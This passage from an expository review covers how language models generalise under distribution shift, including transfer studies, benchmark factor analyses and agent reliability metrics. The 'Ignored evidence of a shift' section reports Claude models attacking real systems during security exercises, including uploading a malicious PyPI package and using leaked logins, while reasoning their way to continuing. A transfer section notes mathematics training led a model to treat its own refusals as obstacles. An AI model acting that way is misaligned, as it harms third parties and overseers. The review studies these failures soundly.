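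Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial puzzles may miss much of the richness of natural language, and that secrecy about training data makes their account hard to test on commercial models. They also trained two existing language models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), further on the puzzles, and both showed the same pattern of failure. But this extra training rewarded the models for reproducing a narrow set of examples, so the result does not show whether they could have combined the two operations if someone had explained the rules in English.

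The small experiments show that a model can perform very well on familiar cases and still fail completely on new combinations of the same parts. We cannot infer from them how often this happens in a model with much broader training.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Outside researchers cannot control what a frontier model has seen, but unsolved mathematical problems can substitute for that control, since a solution that nobody has found cannot be in the training data. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems across most areas of mathematics, more than a hundred of them with computer-checked proofs. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, together with the company's Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

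According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Within a few months, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) sees no precedent for this in the history of science.

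Unpublished work could still have leaked into a model's training. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, a mathematician suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denied this. Even if the model did draw on his work, that could hardly explain hundreds of solutions in unrelated areas.

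Domain contamination is a more serious possibility, because the models had not seen these proofs but had seen an enormous number of others. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security) sorted the results up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that counterexamples, which might seem easier because a search can sometimes find one by chance, made up only 21% of OpenAI's October results.

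A model can produce results far outside its training data by applying known techniques in new ways. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer described finding one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. Mathematicians have long prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. They are still studying Alpöge's proof to learn how it works.

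The proofs combine familiar parts in a new way, which the letter models could not do. The brittleness that Zhao and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of language models or of chain-of-thought reasoning. The proofs do not show what made the difference. It could be broader data, larger networks or training aimed at reasoning, but no published experiment has varied these one at a time in a model this strong.

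### Why mathematics may be special

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results such as the one on unit distances as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research mathematics. The phrase is apt because such results don't show that AI can do so reliably. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372, or 9%. It released no data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so nobody outside the company can tell what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

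In mathematics this hardly matters, because people can check a proof and throw away the failures. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. After 300 attempts it has a 95% chance of having found at least one, and a checking program will pick it out. The same system in a hospital would offer 300 treatments, about three of them right, with no program to say which. (Repeated attempts cannot be the whole story of the October results. Leech and colleagues report that each took an average of only about three hours of the computing that OpenAI sells to ordinary subscribers.)

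Even in mathematics, a computer checks only the statement it is given. *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, from Tom's Guide, describes a website where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems. Some agents produced valid proofs of the wrong statement because someone had mistranslated the original question into Lean, a formal proof language. Mathematicians can usually spot and correct such a mistake. In medicine and law, translating the question is often the hardest part of the job, since no formal statement captures what would be best for a particular patient or what a court will consider reasonable.

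Mathematics also has no concept shift, because a theorem stays true once proved. By contrast, a treatment can stop working when bacteria become resistant, and a new statute can void a contract that was valid last year. A model can therefore generalize far beyond its training data in mathematics without having to detect that something it learned is no longer true.

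## Training in one field and testing in another

A model that proves theorems may have a general ability to reason, or only skills that work in mathematics. If the ability is general, more training in mathematics should also improve the model's performance in other subjects. In 2025 and 2026 several groups studied this by training language models in one field, usually mathematics or programming, and testing them in others, including medicine and law. The earlier studies found that the result depended on the training method. Later studies attributed much of the difference between methods to the training data and the length of training.

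### Imitation and reinforcement

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from an enormous amount of text. Developers then usually train this "base model" further in one of two ways, or both.

The first is imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token in worked answers written by people or by another model.

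The second is reinforcement learning (RL). Here the model writes its own answers, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful answers more likely. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and each answer gets the score

(its reward − the average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement therefore works only on problems the model can already solve sometimes, whereas with imitation it can learn from solutions it would never have found.

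### From mathematics to medicine and law

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the base model Qwen3-14B both ways on the same mathematics problems. A larger model supplied the worked answers for imitation.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
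| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both methods roughly quadrupled the score in competition mathematics, and both raised the science score. But imitation made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement improved every score in the table. The medical score changed by less than three points under either method.

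Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, included more tests from medicine and law. They used only reinforcement learning, on a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems, and a third on 40,000 questions from a mix of other subjects.

| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on programming | Trained on other subjects |
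|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Training in mathematics had no effect on performance in law, mixed effects in medicine and a harmful effect in finance. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between fields with similar patterns of reasoning. Mathematics and programming problems are both solved in definite steps, while legal and medical questions require background knowledge and judgement.

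The last column weakens this conclusion, because training on other subjects didn't help with law or finance either. If even that training can't raise a small model's score, the fact that mathematics training didn't raise it is weak evidence about transfer. The same mathematics training also affected another model, Llama-3.2-3B, very differently. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its LegalBench score stayed at about 59%. The model is very unlikely to have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems. More likely, it already had the knowledge and became better at using it or at presenting its answers.

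### Why the two methods might differ

Reinforcement trains a model on its own answers, so it mostly strengthens things the model already does. Imitation trains it to copy someone else's writing, including habits unrelated to getting the answer right. Huan and colleagues measured how much each method had changed the model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. On the instruction-following test, it was 0.283 after one version of imitation and 0.019 after reinforcement. When asked for a resignation email, the imitation-trained model kept producing words that suit long calculations, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

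Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon. When they trained Qwen3-14B to imitate worked answers to about 20,000 mathematics problems, a single pass through the data gave the familiar weak transfer. They then continued for eight passes. On MMLU-Pro, an examination that covers 14 subjects, including law, health and economics, the score fell from 61.8% to 37.8% early in the first pass, then recovered and reached 74.4%. (That figure also includes mathematics and physics questions, so it doesn't show how much the model improved in law.)

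The recovery depended on the data and the model. Training on short human-written solutions of mixed quality left the MMLU-Pro score slightly below where it started. A model with 1.7 billion parameters ended up worse at science and programming than before. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found no sign that larger models transfer better. However, they compared models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, and some of the larger and smaller versions came from different base models.

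The amount of data matters too. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically uses several answers to each problem, while imitation often uses only one. They trained a model by imitation on as many answers as reinforcement learning had generated, about 138,000, including wrong ones. On 12 tests outside mathematics, it did about as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning, and with the best mixture of sources it did better. But 90% of the answers in that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation may only have passed on abilities that reinforcement learning had produced.

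Hou and colleagues think the extra answers helped because they contained more of the rare solution methods. Checking only the result rewards any method that works, while imitation mostly teaches the methods that are common in the data. They proved a version of this for a very simple network. After reinforcement, the network used all the correct methods for a question about equally often, so it could answer new questions on which only one of those methods works. After imitation, it could answer them only if the method they needed had been common enough in its training.

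### What a gain may really measure

A higher score after training doesn't always mean better reasoning. Hou and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% on MMLU-Pro before training and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Ren and colleagues tested the same base model with their own setup and got 34.8%. Much of the apparent 36.5-point gain may therefore come from giving answers in a form the scoring program could read.

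The same problem can make a model appear to have lost ability when it hasn't. After imitating answers from a stronger model, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, which is worse than guessing. Hu and colleagues also surveyed 18 published models and found that reinforcement learning had raised scores by an average of 2.9 points in the fields they trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. One of those models fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on a true-or-false test about tables, where guessing would score 50%. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) handles the issue better. Its base model scored 13% on a mathematics test, largely because it ignored the answer template. Imitation taught it the template and the score rose to 55%, so the paper counts only the further rise to 65%, after reinforcement learning, as transfer.

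A fair comparison also has to account for the model's earlier training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, built a collection of problems called GURU and used it to train models on six fields, one at a time. Mathematics, programming and science scores rose even when the training came from another field. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved little unless the model was trained on that kind of problem. They suggest that base models have already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and that almost any reinforcement learning elicits what they learned. In some models, even rewarding random answers raises mathematics scores.

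The same could happen in medicine if the original training data included many examination questions, a form of domain contamination. One check is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. On competition mathematics, Cheng and colleagues' smaller base model caught up with its trained version when each had 64 attempts, so reinforcement had mostly increased how often the model produced solutions it could already find. On a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in the original data, the trained model still did better, which looks more like a new skill.

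Longer reasoning is another possible explanation for the improvement. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, answers to science questions grew from about 1,000 tokens to 9,000. Some of the improvement might disappear if the base model were given the same amount of computing, for example by generating nine answers and choosing the most common one. But length alone doesn't explain the improvement, because early in training the answers averaged 23,000 tokens and accuracy was well below where it had started. Cheng and colleagues also found that answers became shorter as a model trained on programming, logic and tables, even though its rewards increased.

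### What carries over

Ren and colleagues' best evidence for a shared skill comes from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained Qwen3-14B on 20,000 worked games that included all the false starts and checks. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 77.8% to 91.5%, and its programming score rose from 37.5% to 43.8%. The game contains no programming, so the model had probably learned to try something, check it and go back if it failed. Its MMLU-Pro score rose by less than four points, and it got slightly worse at following instructions.

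How a problem is solved seems to matter more than its subject, even within mathematics. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) compared training examples that shared a topic with the test problems, such as probability, with examples that shared a method of solution, such as counting the same thing in two ways. Examples with the same method helped more in all 40 comparisons. If this holds more widely, training on mathematics should help with the parts of law and medicine that need careful deduction, such as working out whether a contract's conditions are met, but do little for the parts that depend on knowing precedents or symptoms.

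Training can also carry unwanted habits into other fields. Ren and colleagues tested their model with harmful requests before and after the mathematics training, and the share that got a fully harmful answer rose from 20% to 54%. When they trained on the same problems and final solutions but left out the long reasoning, the share rose only to 23%. They suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and that it had come to treat its own refusals as obstacles.

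Transfer between fields may also be stronger in one direction than the other. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared tasks whose answers a program can check and open-ended tasks, such as conversation. Training a model on conversation, with a second model scoring its answers, improved its performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did. But rewards from an answer-checking program improved performance on open-ended tasks only up to a point. Many questions in law and politics are open-ended.

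Studies that train on several fields disagree on how much the fields interfere. Cheng and colleagues found that mixing all six fields did about as well as training on each alone, or better. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained a model on mathematics, science and logic one after another, and its average accuracy ranged from 56% to 70% depending on the order.

### Transfer and robustness

If training in mathematics raised a model's score on a medical examination from 60% to 70%, and the researchers had ruled out format, longer answers and earlier exposure as explanations, the gain would be good evidence of a skill that mathematics and medicine share. It would not show that the model is robust to changes within medicine, such as a new guideline that reverses the recommended treatment for a disease.

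To test that, researchers would have to measure effective robustness before and after the mathematics training. Each measurement would need one medical score on ordinary cases and another on cases from, for example, a different country. The cross-field studies report only one score per test, and their legal and medical tests are fixed sets of questions.

Weak transfer is not strong evidence against general intelligence either. A mathematician who knows no law would do no better on a bar examination after another year of mathematics, but this would not show that the mathematician lacks general intelligence. Under Chollet's definition, it matters more whether training in mathematics lets a model learn law from fewer examples. These studies did not test this, because they measured only what models could do straight after training in another field. Their models, which had between 1.5 billion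 and 32 billion parameters, were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

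## Comparisons across many models

To test whether more capable models are more robust to distribution shift, researchers need each model's scores on ordinary and shifted cases. They also need many models, because any two differ in much besides capability. If general intelligence brings robustness, models with higher ordinary scores should at least have higher shifted scores, and perhaps their scores should also drop less under shift.

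### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues had found a close link between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same link with satellite images, wildlife photographs and a task where a network estimates an object's orientation. It held across network designs, training set sizes and lengths of training. But the more accurate networks gained only as much under shift as the linear trend predicted, so their effective robustness was close to zero. The link was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for slides of human tissue from new hospitals.

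A much larger study in 2022, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, found that a line is only one of several possible patterns. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues took nine network designs already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on one dataset, such as clip art of everyday objects. They then tested them on another dataset with the same kinds of object, such as sketches. Altogether they trained more than 31,000 networks and compared 172 pairs of datasets.

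| Pattern | Accuracy under shift | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Rises with accuracy on familiar data | Clip art to sketches |
| Vertical line | Varies widely among networks that do equally well on familiar data | Sketches to photographs |
| Horizontal line | Stays near zero for every network | Infographics to quick doodles |
| Cloud | Has hardly any relation to accuracy on familiar data | Wildlife at one camera site to another |

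None of the 172 dataset pairs showed a falling line, so higher accuracy on familiar data never systematically came with lower accuracy under shift. Of the measures developers could compute from familiar data, accuracy was also the best predictor of accuracy under shift. Wenzel and colleagues found that a network's scores on artificially corrupted images added little to the prediction once its accuracy on familiar data was known.

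Even the more accurate designs lost a great deal of accuracy on shifted images. On average across the datasets, the error rate for networks of the best design more than tripled, from 10.1% on familiar images to 36.4% on shifted ones. For the worst design, it rose from 14.5% to 44.3%.

Wenzel and colleagues found that the ranking of networks looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next, and whatever made a network robust to one change often failed to help with another. This counts against the idea that the vertical pattern appeared only because the familiar test was too easy to separate good networks from mediocre ones. If that were the reason, the same few designs should have performed best on every shifted dataset.

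Models that are more accurate on the original data can also be less accurate on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to cause this negative correlation. They also proved that, under certain conditions, a simple linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data. To illustrate, a network can fit a mislabelled X-ray only by relying on something other than the disease, such as a mark at the edge of the film. This may reduce accuracy only slightly at the original hospital but a lot at one whose films have different marks. Hospital and court records probably contain more labelling errors than the research collections in which Wenzel and colleagues found no negative correlation, so their finding may not apply to such records.

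### From one shift to another

Wenzel and colleagues found that when a task had several shifted datasets, a network's accuracy on some of them best predicted its accuracy on the rest. This held after they controlled for in-distribution accuracy, so some robustness carried over between related shifts.

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in language models. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For instance, "a woman has animals near her" follows from "a woman is feeding two dogs". The researchers trained each model on up to 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI, and tested it on seven other datasets at several points during training.

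They then removed the effect of ordinary accuracy, much as effective robustness does. For each shifted test, they took the model's score and subtracted the score predicted from its accuracy on familiar data at the same point in training. If the remainders for two tests rise and fall together throughout training, whatever helps the model with one shift also helps it with the other. The correlation between these remainders is called a partial correlation.

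Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in the partial correlations between tests. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and the correlations were no stronger in larger models. The final scores were also uneven. The table gives some of them for models trained on SNLI. Guessing would score 50% on every test.

| Model (parameters) | SNLI (familiar) | MNLI | SciTail | HANS | PAWS |
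|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (2.7 billion) | 94.2% | 78.6% | 74.1% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| OPT (30 billion) | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 58.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 (7 billion) | 90.6% | 70.7% | 56.9% | 61.8% | 64.6% |
| OLMo2 (32 billion) | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 69.6% |

The larger OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but no better than chance on PAWS, which consists of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. The small OLMo2 model, which was less accurate on familiar data, scored 15 points higher than the OPT model on PAWS and 20 points lower on SciTail. Testing the two models on only one of these sets would have led to the wrong conclusion about which was more robust.

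These results are weak evidence against a single robustness trait. The partial correlations compare stages in the training of one model, not different models. They suggest that a model does not gain or lose one general kind of robustness as it learns a task. They do not show whether a much more capable model would do better on all seven tests. In the table, the larger model of each family usually did better, although the OLMo2 model with 13 billion parameters did worse than the one with 7 billion on all of these tests. Boglioni and colleagues also studied only one task, used no model above about 30 billion parameters, and could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets in their original training.

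The disagreement with Wenzel and colleagues may come from the choice of shifts. Several of the image tasks changed the style of picture or the camera site, so a network that coped with one change had a fair chance of coping with the next. Researchers built some of the language tests to expose weaknesses that earlier tests had missed, and a model can overcome one of these weaknesses without overcoming the others. HANS, for example, catches models that rely on superficial cues.

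### A general factor in test scores

Results on ordinary benchmarks look much more like evidence of a single trait. When psychologists give people many mental tests, they use factor analysis to find out whether a few hidden quantities could account for the pattern of scores. The method starts from the correlations between tests. In the simplest case, K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, and the largest component accounts for a share

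(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

of the variation in scores. With five unrelated tests the share is 20%, since each test varies on its own. If they all correlate at 0.5 it is 60%, and at 0.9 it is 92%.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied factor analysis to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, which covered common sense, reading, mathematics and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with usually 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a stronger general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

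A general factor in test scores can reflect something other than intelligence. Suppose a school tests all its pupils, aged 6 to 16, in reading, arithmetic and the high jump. The scores will correlate strongly because older pupils do better at all three, and factor analysis will find a general factor that is mostly age. For language models, the equivalent of age could be size and training data. Newer models tend to be larger and to train on more text about every subject, so all their scores rise together.

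Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters. Scores on the factor rose fastest up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. If the relation were a straight line, size would account for about 29% of the differences between models' scores.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested the effect of release date. Among 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark. After Krakauer subtracted this trend, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the first component's share was 77%. Steady progress over time explains only part of the first component. But models released in the same month can differ in size and amount of training data, so the 77% share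 is not a measure of intelligence.

The tests may also share content. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor arises whenever each test draws on many small skills and different tests share some of those skills, even if no single ability is needed for all of them. Several of Ilić and Gignac's tests came from the same collection of examination questions, and some of these correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. None of their tests measured spatial ability, which is one reason they called the factor "artificial general ability" rather than artificial general intelligence. They also left open whether the models' scores reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills acquired in training.

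Krakauer argues that the factor weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among four released from September 2024 onwards. Four models are too few to establish a decline. By then the best models were also scoring close to the maximum on some of these tests, which leaves little variation to correlate.

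Krakauer also argues for specialisation on the grounds that most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. That average is mostly a result of the calculation, because when five benchmarks contribute about equally to the first component, subtracting it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero, and their average correlation has to be about −1/4. The individual correlations are more informative. Models that were unusually good at hard mathematics for their overall level also tended to be unusually good at graduate-level science, and those that were unusually good at school arithmetic tended to be better at programming.

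A general factor in these scores is some evidence that abilities rise together across fields, but none of the three studies measured how models respond to shift. Wenzel and colleagues included shifted scores in a factor analysis of image classifiers. One factor covered accuracy on familiar, corrupted and deliberately altered images, and it also accounted for much of the accuracy under natural shift. A second factor appeared almost only in the shifted scores, so ordinary ability explained much but not all of these classifiers' robustness. Calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its success rate, had a separate factor.

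### Twelve measures of reliability

An agent built on a language model can browse the web, run programs and change records, so its mistakes can do more damage than a wrong answer on an exam. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The most recent included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

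Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on two benchmarks. They took 165 questions from GAIA, which may require web searches, files and calculations. They also used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. In these tasks, the agent works for an airline's customer service and has to change bookings or issue refunds according to the company's rules. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers introduced faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. They derived four dimensions with twelve measures from the way safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries evaluate systems.

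| Dimension | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or users reword their requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
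| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five gets 0.04. Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore differ greatly in consistency. One might solve the same 60% of tasks every time and have perfect consistency. Another might solve every task in three runs out of five, so it would get a given task right five times in a row only about 8% of the time.

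The researchers measured robustness by dividing accuracy under the changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and capping the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% gets 0.75. This accounts for ordinary ability more simply than effective robustness does, because it doesn't require a line fitted to other models.

### Two years of progress

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they allow only a small set of actions, whereas in GAIA the agent works on the open web. This explanation fits Marcus's distinction between closed and open-ended problems, but a comparison of two benchmarks that also differ in other ways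 cannot confirm it.

Most agents repeated the same kinds of action from run to run but varied their order. More seriously, they often failed on tasks they had solved in another run, even though the researchers had turned off deliberate randomness in every model that allowed it. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change what an agent does.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models know more ways to solve a problem and therefore vary more. Another possible reason is that the formula counts an agent that never solves a task as perfectly consistent on it. The researchers noticed this effect on GAIA's hardest questions, where some models became more consistent by failing every time. Some of the small models' advantage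 in consistency may therefore come from failing reliably, which is useful only if someone knows which tasks they will fail.

The robustness scores depended greatly on the kind of change. Most agents scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data arrived in a new format, such as "2:00 PM" in place of "14:00:00". But the fault test was mild, because only about 2% of tool calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would end in a lasting failure. The program introduced a fault into 20% of calls, then retried up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test many format changes that occur in practice, such as a company reorganising its database.

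Rewording the request caused more trouble. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions. On the open web, the same misreading can lead to a different search, and each later step builds on the mistake. But some of the rewordings, written by an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, did not mean exactly the same thing as the originals. In one published example, a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower became an easier question about Paris. Other rewordings may have made questions harder, so some of the lost accuracy may not reflect poor robustness.

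Calibration improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but on GAIA the models' confidence scores got no better at separating their correct answers from their wrong ones. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence on every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a hospital or law firm pick out the cases that need a human. A system with limited abilities can be reliable if it hands over the cases it can't do, but these results suggest that greater capability does not automatically bring the ability to recognise those cases.

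The small rise in overall reliability also partly reflects how the researchers built the score. Two of the three robustness measures were already near their maximum and could hardly rise. Two thirds of the consistency score concerns an agent's actions and costs, so an agent that finds the right answer by a different route each time loses points. Auditors may care about that, but many users would not. The individual measures provide stronger evidence, because they show that agents still gave different results on repeated runs and still did worse when prompts were reworded. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one set of tools and instructions around the model, and developers have released several stronger models since.

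### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that separate measures of reliability might become unnecessary if capability keeps rising, because a model that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and its complete confidence would always be justified.

They agree that this is true in the limit but consider it irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder tests. Meanwhile, two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail. Users can avoid giving a model the tasks it fails on if those tasks are identifiable and always the same, but not if it fails on different tasks each time.

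For consistency, the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency is at least (2a − 1)², because consistency is lowest when failures are spread evenly over all tasks. This minimum is only 0.16 at 70% accuracy, but it is 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The existence of harder tests elsewhere doesn't weaken the objection. A company that uses an agent only for refunds cares about its accuracy on refunds, which could approach 100% even if the agent still failed at research.

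Nor are random failures always worse than fixed ones. If an agent answers a question correctly in 80% of runs, the majority answer from five independent runs is correct at least 94% of the time. Repetition does nothing for a question that the agent always gets wrong. (Nor does it help when a single run has already deleted the customer's booking.)

The objection fails for robustness, because an agent could score 100% on a fixed set of requests and still fail when customers phrase them differently. The objection works only if "sufficiently capable" means accurate under every relevant condition, which makes a model robust by definition. Whether models become robust as their ordinary scores rise is an empirical question.

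### Ignored evidence of a shift

The most capable models can also fail by explaining away signs that their situation has changed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration caused a distribution shift by connecting it to the real internet.

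In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. To test whether a lack of evidence had caused this mistake, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the responses the original had received from the internet, one at a time and without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the responses came from real systems.

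Anthropic also restarted the run at several points with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued the attack, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that an agent knows which change has occurred. Here the model could recognise the change when it saw the evidence in isolation, but failed to use that evidence while pursuing a goal.

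The other models failed in different ways. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It realised its mistake and stopped, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the exercise from earlier points. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It became much less likely to proceed after Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to quit a task it had made impossible. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model considered in only 1% of its reasoning steps that the system it then attacked might belong to an unrelated third party.

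Four incidents cannot show how common such failures are. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, but in most of those transcripts the model was probably never in a comparable situation. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, and it had to correct its first account, in which it had accepted too readily that the models believed they were in a simulation. METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating the incidents separately.

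In simulated versions of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Greater capability probably does not explain the whole difference, since Anthropic found that adding exercises designed to teach better conduct also reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Anthropic could not identify a single cause of the original behaviour. Even the lower rate may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated.

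## Evidence from medicine

A new scanner, an outbreak or a new treatment guideline can cause a distribution shift, and moving a model to another hospital can change the equipment, disease rates and guidelines at once. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, points out that hospitals differ in their patients, practices and data quality. For language models, going from examination questions to real patients is a further shift. The writer of an examination question has already picked out the relevant facts, whereas patients often don't know which facts matter.

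Researchers have tested some of these changes much more than others. The studies below compare hospitals, reword questions and use unfamiliar kinds of images, but none tests what happens when a guideline changes.

### A sepsis alarm in many hospitals

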